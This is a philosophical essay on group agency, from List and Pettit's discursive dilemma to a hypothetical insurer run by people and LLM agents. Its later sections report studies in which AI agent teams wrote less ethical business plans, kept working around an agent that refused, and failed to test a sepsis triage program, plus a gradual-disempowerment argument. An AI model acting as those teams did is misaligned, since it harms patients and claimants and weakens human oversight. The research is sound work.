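Consistency is harder for groups than it looks. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates the problem with a court of three judges, an example from earlier work in law and economics. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

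| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the law that all three judges accept. To be consistent, the court has to adopt a view that most of its members reject. If it follows the votes on the two premises, it has to find the defendant liable, although two judges disagree. If it follows the vote on liability, it has to deny either that there was a contract or that the defendant breached it, although two judges accept each claim.

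A group can even make a decision that all its members oppose. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two workers accept each claim, so a group that reasons from the majority's view of each claim will make the sacrifice.

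If every combination of answers to two premises were equally likely, this conflict would arise among three judges in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 percent. For very large groups, the figure approaches 25 percent. Real opinions are rarely so random, and people who share evidence probably face it less often.

The same problem can also arise across votes taken months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Different majorities may have supported the first two policies, and a third may now oppose the spending cuts. A crowd could ignore the conflict, but a party that wants voters to believe its programme has to change one of its positions or defend a conclusion that most of its members dislike.

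No clever voting rule removes the difficulty. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can do all of the following:

- work for every possible combination of consistent opinions
- give every member's opinion equal weight
- settle each question by the votes on that question alone, and treat all questions alike
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

A procedure can meet any three of these requirements, and List and Pettit recommend giving up the third. For instance, a group can settle the premises by majority vote and derive the conclusion from them, so that its view on the conclusion depends on its members' views about the premises.

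These judgments are yes-or-no answers, whereas a generative model contains probabilities. Suppose each judge is completely certain, and the court averages their probabilities. The court then gives a probability of 2/3 to the contract, 2/3 to the breach and 1/3 to both. These numbers are consistent, because two things can each be likely without being likely together. The contradiction returns only when the court has to tell the defendant whether to pay and accepts whatever is more likely than not. A group could therefore have a coherent probabilistic model and still need a procedure for turning it into decisions.

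### When it pays to treat a group as an agent

List and Pettit also borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that whether something has beliefs depends on how we can best predict it. Moen explains this with a computer that plays chess. We take the physical stance if we predict its moves from its circuits, which would take an enormous amount of work. We take the design stance if we assume it will do what its makers designed it to do. We take the intentional stance if we treat it as a rational opponent that knows the rules and wants to win, and ask what such an opponent would do next. For Dennett, a system is an agent if the intentional stance gives us predictive power we couldn't get otherwise.

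Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On a realist view, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have a virus, because both are questions about what is inside them. On the view he calls interpretationism, it is more like asking whether they have style or talent. Interpretationism makes group agents easier to accept, because a group such as a court would not need anything like a brain to have beliefs.

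Interpretationism supports the claim that a society is a single agent only if treating the society as having beliefs improves our predictions of what it does. Proponents of the free energy principle often say only that a system behaves as if it had beliefs, which for an interpretationist is close to saying that it has them. But if we can describe a society as minimizing free energy whatever it does, that description doesn't improve our predictions.

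Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and no single chemical mechanism covers exactly these cases. They are alike in that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A simple thermostat responds through the same switch every time, so describing the switch is enough to explain its behavior. By this standard, a town that restores its market sometimes through loans and sometimes by recruiting traders from elsewhere is a better candidate for agency than one that always uses the same method.

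Individualists reply that talk of group agents is only shorthand. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members, but denies that the group therefore controls them. The members decide what to vote on and can vote insincerely. Suppose the judges in the court vote on the premises, and Judge 2, who cares mainly about sparing the defendant, pretends to believe that there was no breach. The vote on the breach is then two to one against, and the defendant goes free. The court's official view is that there was no breach, although two of its three judges think that the defendant's conduct was one. Treating the court as a rational agent weighing evidence doesn't explain this result, because it depends on what Judge 2 wanted.

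Moen thinks group agency can still be a useful fiction. For example, scholars of international relations often say that one country's planned defence spending depends on what it believes another country will spend. They usually mean this as a convenient way to predict what governments will do, without supposing that a country really has a mind.

Moen's objection is strong where members care a lot about their private aims and can easily misreport their views, but it doesn't show that individual-level accounts always predict better. Suppose the court has ruled in several cases that emails can form a valid contract. A lawyer can use these rulings to predict that it will enforce the next email contract, even if she knows nothing about the judges' private opinions and some of them have since retired. If judges often voted like Judge 2, such predictions would fail more often. We can therefore test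 which account predicts better for each group. Even when the group-level account does, members' conflicting aims can mislead us about what the group wants, as they did in Waade and colleagues' simulation.

### Six collectives

The following table applies these criteria to typical examples of six kinds of collective. The first two columns come from the discussion of planning and autonomy, and the other four come from List and Pettit's account.

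| | Compares possible futures | Sustains itself | Has representations | Has goals | Acts on them | Removes contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Market | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Language community | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ant colony | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
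| State | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

When an ox breaks loose on market day and everyone runs, each person sees the ox and wants to get away from it. That is enough to explain why the crowd runs, without attributing a belief to the crowd itself. This could change quickly if the same people gathered at a locked ditch gate, agreed on a demand and chose three people to negotiate for them.

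A market is a harder case because it resembles an agent in some ways but has no goal that it tries to reach. It sustains itself, since buyers attract sellers and sellers attract buyers. Its prices carry information about scarcity that few traders have. It also removes some contradictions. If salt is cheaper at one end of the square, somebody will buy it there and resell it at the other end until the prices are close. According to Moen, Pettit himself accepts that talk of what the bond market believes or wants is metaphorical.

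A language community keeps itself going because people learn the language from its speakers and then pass it on. Yet the language can lose half its verb endings without any person or group intending it. An academy that issues spelling rules may be an agent, but it isn't the community, and speakers often ignore it.

Ant colonies meet the requirements for agency better than either. In some species that live in rock crevices, scouts inspect possible nest sites and recruit others more readily to the better ones, and the colony moves once enough ants have gathered at one site. Few scouts need to have compared the sites. If the colony splits between two nests, the ants usually reunite in one. The goal, the representation and the action all seem to belong to the colony. Its planning counts as only partial because the ants compare places they have already visited, which needn't involve predicting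 the results of different plans.

A typical firm meets all six criteria, because people design firms to meet them. Its accounts represent its financial position, its budget sets targets, its managers compare forecasts, and its board can notice that the sales plan assumes more stock than the purchasing plan provides. A firm that exists only on paper, or whose owner decides everything, itself meets far fewer of them.

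States have similar arrangements but tolerate more contradictions. One ministry may subsidize tobacco farmers while another pays for advertisements against smoking. A state is also different from the society it governs. Unlike the French language or French cooking, the French government can sign a treaty and be caught breaking it. So even if a state is an agent, premise 5 doesn't follow for its society, whose boundary is much harder to find.

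### Minimizing free energy without agency, and the reverse

We can therefore describe a group as minimizing free energy even if it isn't an agent. Suppose the prices in a market return to normal after a bad harvest. With suitable variables, we can describe the market as minimizing free energy, as we can a pebble, but neither has goals that it acts on.

A group can also be an agent without meeting the conditions that the argument for societies relies on. Suppose some villagers form an association to abolish the toll on a bridge. They elect a committee, collect evidence about what the toll costs farmers, settle their disagreements by voting on premises, and petition the council. Under their charter, the association will dissolve when the toll ends. The association has representations and goals, acts on them and keeps them consistent, so it meets List and Pettit's conditions. But all its members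 discuss the toll with outsiders every day, so every member would be part of the association's Markov blanket and nobody would be inside it. The association also doesn't try to preserve its characteristic states, since it will dissolve if it succeeds.

A proponent could reply that the association expects to dissolve and acts to make that expectation come true. We could probably find a model that describes it this way, but we would be choosing the model to fit a goal we had already found in the charter, so the description wouldn't help us decide whether the association is an agent.

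A system can even become less of an agent as its free energy falls. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that the "ultimate endgame" of adaptive active inference is a world so predictable that nothing remains to be decided, as happens with the sea squirt, which digests its own brain once it has found a place to settle. Similarly, a village whose harvests never failed might stop holding council meetings. Its surroundings would rarely surprise it, but it would have lost the institution it used to compare plans and act on them.

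### Agency and experience

Whether a group is an agent is a different question from whether it feels anything. Schwitzgebel (2015) addresses the second question in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. He argues that materialists, who hold that minds are entirely physical, probably think that rabbits are conscious because rabbits resemble us biologically. They probably also think that aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies were very different. But if they accept consciousness in such aliens, he argues, they should also accept it in an entity whose parts are spread out in space, such as the United States.

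Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, says that the country, with people as some or all of its parts, meets every plausible materialist criterion for consciousness, including monitoring itself and processing complex information. In an earlier post, *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he also pointed out that the United States issues reports about itself and criticizes itself, and he left open whether we should accept that it is conscious or reject materialism. *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) defends a way for materialists to avoid that choice.

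Schwitzgebel's argument depends on the premise that the right kind of complex organization is enough for experience. Neither the free energy principle nor List and Pettit's account supplies this premise. One can calculate variational free energy from probabilities without knowing whether the system feels anything, and List and Pettit's conditions concern what a group represents, wants and does. Someone who accepts the premise could treat a state's planning and self-monitoring as evidence that it has experiences. But one can also reject the premise, agree that the state is an agent, and hold that only its people are conscious.

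## Institutions made of people and AI systems

Firms are among the groups most like agents, and many now give part of their work to AI systems. An insurer might have AI agents read claims, a panel of people and AI agents decide them, and its staff sign the decisions. If the insurer is a single agent, it may make sense to test it as a whole, blame it for its mistakes, and perhaps even ask what others owe it. If it isn't, this makes sense only for the people and programs inside it.

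### Designs for a collective agent

Some researchers want to build collective agents on purpose. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a research plan that Friston and others wrote with funding from the AI company VERSES, proposes a network in which people and machines exchange beliefs and so acquire "shared intelligence". The authors compare it to six people in a dark room who feel a tail, some legs and a trunk, and quickly work out that an elephant is there by telling one another what they feel. They say that the group is "not quite" one brain with twelve hands, because this works only if its members share a language and have similar ideas of what a trunk is.

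The plan starts from ordinary deep learning and moves to systems that act on explicit beliefs, then to systems that plan by considering what they would come to believe, and then to systems that can take their users' perspective. In the last stage, a collective intelligence emerges as these systems interact with one another and with people. The authors allow eight years for this stage and describe even a software demonstration of it as "aspirational". They expect such machines to be easier to audit, because an auditor could query their beliefs directly. But they acknowledge that the technology could reinforce existing biases and abuses of power, and that these concerns "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means".

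de Vries takes up the engineering side of this plan and gives three conditions under which a set of active inference agents forms a larger one. Each agent's sensory and active states have an outward-facing part, which deals with the world beyond the group, and an inward-facing part, which deals with the other agents. The outward-facing parts become the group's Markov blanket. The agents' internal states and everything they use to communicate become the group's internal states. The conditions are:

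- E1, blanket-mediated coupling: the agents affect one another only through their sensory and active states and the surroundings they share, never through a direct link between their internal states.
- E2, timescale separation: each agent's own inference runs faster than the exchange between agents, so that quick fluctuations average out and a few slow group variables remain.
- E3, collective steady state: the probabilities of the group's states and of its surroundings stay constant over time.

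De Vries illustrates the conditions with three robot footballers that signal to their neighbours, and calls the example a "schematic application" rather than a formal derivation. The example also shows how easily outsiders can bypass a group's blanket. When a robot calls for the ball, the call travels through what the scheme counts as the team's interior, but an opponent can hear it too and respond without going through the blanket. E1 doesn't rule this out, because it restricts only how the agents affect one another.

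The conditions also leave out preferences. If each robot prefers to be the one that scores, the team could meet all three conditions and still have no common aim. A proponent could infer the team's preferences from its usual results, but those may not be results that anybody wants.

### The insurer's boundary

Suppose a river floods a kitchen and the owner files an insurance claim. One of the insurer's AI agents reads the policy, another compares the photographs with the builder's estimate, and a third looks for signs of fraud. They send their summaries to a panel of two AI agents and a human adjuster, who decide by majority vote. A clerk then signs the letter and releases any payment. All the AI agents run on large language models.

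The claims, estimates and replies the insurer receives are natural candidates for its sensory states. Its letters, payments and requests for documents would be its active states, and the summaries and votes would be its internal states. The insurer has a better boundary than the football team in one respect, because claimants can't listen to its panel. But the adjuster lives in the same town as many of the customers and saw the water in their street, so her opinions carry information about their homes that didn't come through the mail.

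The language models create a less obvious leak. Suppose many claimants write their letters with an assistant that runs on the same model as the insurer's readers. When the developer updates the model, the assistants and the readers change at the same time. A researcher who had all of the insurer's mail up to the update could still learn something new about how claimants will write by testing one of the readers. The update is a common cause that correlates the inside with the outside, even though no message has passed between them. The researcher can fix this by counting the model's version as another sensory state, but only if they know that the claimants use the same model.

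The insurer therefore meets E1 only partly. Its members communicate mainly through messages and files, but this isn't enough to screen them from the outside.

E2 is doubtful here because it requires inference within members to be faster than exchange between them. The AI agents exchange messages within seconds, while the adjuster may need months to notice that a certain builder inflates his estimates. The AI agents may also do part of their reasoning by passing messages to one another, and then there is no clear line between inference within an agent and exchange between agents.

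Assumption E3 fails over any long period because developers replace their models, lawmakers change the rules, and floods may become more common. It might be close enough to true over a few quiet months between updates.

The derivation also assumes that each member is already an active inference agent. Training a language model on text lowers surprise in the technical sense, because it raises the probability the model gives to the next word. But the model doesn't choose that text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Its parameters usually stay fixed during use, and it may start each insurance claim with no record of the last one. It also has no obvious preference prior. Whether the human adjuster and clerk are active inference agents is a separate, unsettled question.

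The insurer could still be an agent. De Vries's conditions are meant only to be sufficient, so a group that fails them might qualify by List and Pettit's standard of having representations and goals and acting on them. But the insurer's managers can't use this derivation to conclude that their system has a model and preferences of its own.

### Three separate decisions

Someone may ask whether the insurer is one agent to predict what it will do, to decide whom to blame, or to find out whether it matters morally for its own sake. Each of these purposes calls for different evidence.

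| Decision | What would support it | Role of the free energy principle |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the insurer as an agent to predict it | Better forecasts than its members' separate habits or a simple rule provide | Optional, as a source of models to try |
| Hold the insurer responsible | Legal personhood, or an ability to judge and correct its own conduct | None |
| Give the insurer moral standing | Reasons to think that it has experiences or interests of its own | None, without a further theory of consciousness |

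These questions can have different answers. A forecaster might find it useful to treat the insurer as an agent without thinking it deserves blame. A court might make it pay damages even if its decisions were too erratic to forecast.

### Predicting a team from its members

Experiments with AI agents give a good practical reason to study a team as a whole. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for clients, such as a bank that wanted higher profits, in scenarios based on conduct that American regulators had punished. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters also gave the teams' proposals a lower average ethics score, 0.38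 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

This was partly because the teams divided the work. Agents with a narrow task, such as making financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. With Claude Opus 4.5, however, the gap almost disappeared in the proposals and in one of the two software tasks, though it remained in the other. The two GPT models showed little sign of it.

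In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and for remedies. In one experiment, a manager agent and eight coding agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching the required 27 would have cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

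With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But in recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Tests of one agent alone, or of the team on a different task, would therefore have predicted the team's behavior poorly.

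Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients and to try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap, although the evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. They tested only Claude models, so the remedy may not work as well with other models.

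Groups can also acquire tendencies that none of their members has alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that when language models coordinate on a shared convention, the group can become biased even if each model is unbiased. Coordination can also amplify or reverse the models' existing biases. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) proposes to explain such patterns by starting from the rules of local interaction and working up to the population, and neither paper's account depends on the free energy principle.

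These teams contained only AI agents, and it isn't clear how far the results apply to the insurer. The adjuster might notice a problem that every AI agent treats as somebody else's job, or she might assume that the AI agents have already checked. Experiments on mixed teams would need to vary the number of people, their authority and the time they have for each decision.

### What a fitted model could add

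Testing the whole insurer would show that it makes mistakes, and a fitted group-level model could help explain them. The method Waade and colleagues used on simulated voters should suit the insurer, because it records what it receives and does at every step.

Suppose 90 percent of insurance claims of a certain kind are honest, and an AI reader flags an inconsistency four times as often in dishonest claims as in honest ones. A flag should lower the odds that a claim is honest from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 0.69. An insurer that pays whenever this probability is above 0.5 should still pay a flagged claim.

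Now suppose the fraud agent repeats the flag in its own report, and the panel treats the two reports as independent. The odds fall to 9 to 16, a probability of 0.36, and the insurer refuses. Each member would pass a test on a single report, because each gives a flag its correct weight of 4, but the insurer acts as if the weight were 16.

The refusals alone wouldn't reveal this, because an insurer that gave flags the correct weight but paid only claims with a probability of honesty above 0.75 would refuse the same ones. To tell the two apart, an analyst could look at claims that nobody screens for inconsistencies. If 60 percent of those are honest, an insurer that counts flags twice will pay them, and one with a strict threshold will refuse them. The remedies also differ. To fix double counting, the managers would have to stop agents from repeating one another's findings, while a strict threshold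 would have to be lowered.

An analyst could do all this with ordinary Bayesian statistics. Active inference would be useful if a model that includes preferences and planning made better forecasts, for example of when the insurer will ask for more documents before deciding.

### Holding the insurer responsible

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) points out that organized groups and autonomous AI systems raise similar moral questions because both can be goal-directed agents without being human. He suggests that a group agent is an AI system whose hardware is social instead of electronic. On this view, the insurer's hardware is partly social and partly electronic.

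He argues that if our best theories can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, we have a provisional reason to think that they are agents, much as we have reason to believe in gravity. The argument doesn't require a Markov blanket or a steady state. But an individualist such as Moen would deny that our theories need group agents, and to apply the argument to the insurer, we would have to compare explanations that treat it as an agent with explanations that don't.

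List worries about responsibility gaps, in which a harm would have been somebody's fault if one person had caused it, but the people involved don't bear enough responsibility to account for it. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate.

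The insurer could produce a less visible harm of this kind. Suppose that its three AI readers each ask for one more document in 20 percent of claims, independently of one another. About 49 percent of claimants then receive at least one request. If 30 percent of those claimants give up, the insurer discourages about 15 percent of all claimants, although every request was reasonable and nobody intended to discourage anyone. A fitted model might even attribute to the insurer a preference for abandoned claims, although no member has that preference.

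In List's view, we can avoid such gaps by holding the group agent itself responsible, in addition to its members. The law already does this to a large extent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) distinguishes collective legal agency, with the corporation as the standard example, from the more controversial idea of collective moral agency. The debate over whether the German people were responsible for the atrocities of the Second World War concerns collective moral agency. A court can therefore order the insurer to compensate its claimants without deciding whether the insurer is a moral agent.

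Blaming the institution may shield the people in it. Suppose a manager at an insurer tells the AI systems that read claims to treat those from a poor district as suspicious. The insurer saves $12 million, pays a $5 million fine when a regulator finds out, and gives the manager a bonus. If the fine is the only penalty, the next manager has good reason to do the same.

On List's account, the manager is still to blame, because a group's responsibility doesn't cancel that of its members. People remain answerable for what they knowingly and willingly do on the group's behalf, for what they authorize as directors or owners, and for how they design the organization. *How to Count AIs* (2026) takes a similar position in proposing "A-corps", legal entities that would answer for changing collections of AI agents and connect them to responsible humans. The corporate form would not protect people who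 directly order wrongdoing.

The same distinctions can protect people from unfair blame. If the clerk signs 300 letters in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each and can hardly know what she is approving. Most of the responsibility for a bad refusal then lies with whoever set her quota and designed the process around it.

This reply works only if investigators can find out who did what. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that with autonomous AI agents, responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". If AI agents rewrite one another's instructions many times a day, the manager's order may be hard to trace, so the insurer would need to keep records of those instructions.

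Voting makes the problem harder. Like List and Pettit's three workers, the panel's members could vote on each point separately and reach a decision that all of them oppose. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a theorem by Braham and van Hees that, for decisions of this type, a procedure that avoids both gaps in responsibility and fragmented responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the outcome. The insurer could give the adjuster the final say, but she would then need enough time and information to use it. Otherwise the insurer must accept some gap or fragmentation among the members, which is a good reason to hold it responsible as well.

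*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who hold that nobody can close such gaps, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope. The deflationists have a strong case here on compensation, because the insurer has assets and claimants can sue it. Their case is weaker on blame, since damages don't settle whether anyone acted wrongly.

List recommends that regulators permit AI systems to act on their own in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on their liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that a transfer of liability can fill a responsibility gap only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. The objection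 about transfers seems right, because a contract that determines who pays for the readers' mistakes doesn't by itself make the payer blameworthy.

### Whether the insurer matters morally

We can hold the insurer liable without thinking that we would wrong it by closing it down. List tentatively supports limited rights and legal personhood for some corporate and AI agents. He suggests that AI systems might have a claim to stronger moral status if they became conscious, but he considers this very hypothetical.

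The vocabulary of the free energy literature can be misleading here. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* calls one of its stages "sentient intelligence", but a note defines "sentient" as responsive to sensory impressions, not necessarily conscious. The paper leaves open whether shared intelligence would create a new collective mind. It does say that a network of shared intelligence must protect the individuality of the people in it, partly because each person knows things that nobody else does.

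If one of the insurer's AI readers turned out to be conscious, we would have reason to care about that reader, as we already do about the adjuster, but it wouldn't follow that the insurer has experiences of its own. Until there is evidence that it does, closing the insurer harms only its staff, customers and perhaps its AI agents.

### Replacing the people one by one

Suppose the insurer originally had five people handle each claim, then replaced three of them with AI agents, one at a time, leaving only the adjuster and the clerk. If we define the insurer's boundary by roles, the replacements don't change it. Claims still come in and letters still go out. If the developers trained the AI agents on past decisions, a model fitted to the old records may forecast the new ones just as well.

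An insurer that replaces staff with AI agents may weaken a safeguard against improper orders. After a severe flood, for example, the directors could order everyone to refuse valid claims to save cash. If each person has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing or alerting the regulator, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent with five people, 19 percent with two and zero with none. Managers can't tell from the records of ordinary years whether this safeguard has weakened, because those records contain no such order. The AI agents might object too, but in the study by Shen and colleagues, agents often carried on without those that refused. The managers would have to test how the whole system responds to an improper order.

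Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems have needed human work, which gives people influence even where nobody planned it. A government funded by taxes has to keep its citizens productive and fairly cooperative, while one funded by oil can ignore them more. Governments also need people to carry out their orders, so officials can use their discretion and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

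If AI systems take over most of this work, people could lose much of that influence without any AI system seizing power. Competition would push each firm and government to replace people, and those that refused would fall behind. The losses could also reinforce one another. As wages fell, people would have less say as consumers, and firms could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

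Without staff, the insurer would lose the safeguard of employees who might refuse an order. But it would still need customers who could pay premiums and move to a competitor, and regulators could still inspect it. Its dependence on people would end only if those pressures weakened too. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about changes across a whole society than about any single firm.

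This argument doesn't use the free energy principle, and adding the principle wouldn't strengthen it. An insurer without any people could keep to its characteristic states and rarely receive a surprising claim while serving its customers badly. The argument also doesn't require the insurer to be an agent, because competition can produce these results even if no institution has a goal of its own.

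Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios rely too much on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it down, so society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it. Those conflicts might stop or reverse the trend, or they might cause severe disruption before AI systems become powerful enough to do so.

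The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, but they answer mainly with further reasons why resistance might fail. In the insurer's case, claimants who learned that no human being reads their claims might switch to a competitor, sue, or campaign for a law that requires a human adjuster. The insurer might spend some of its savings on lobbying against that law. Researchers could study which effect is stronger by comparing insurers that have replaced different shares of their staff. If complaints, lawsuits and lost customers changed decisions as quickly at the most automated insurers as at the others, that would count against the fear that replacing staff weakens people's influence.
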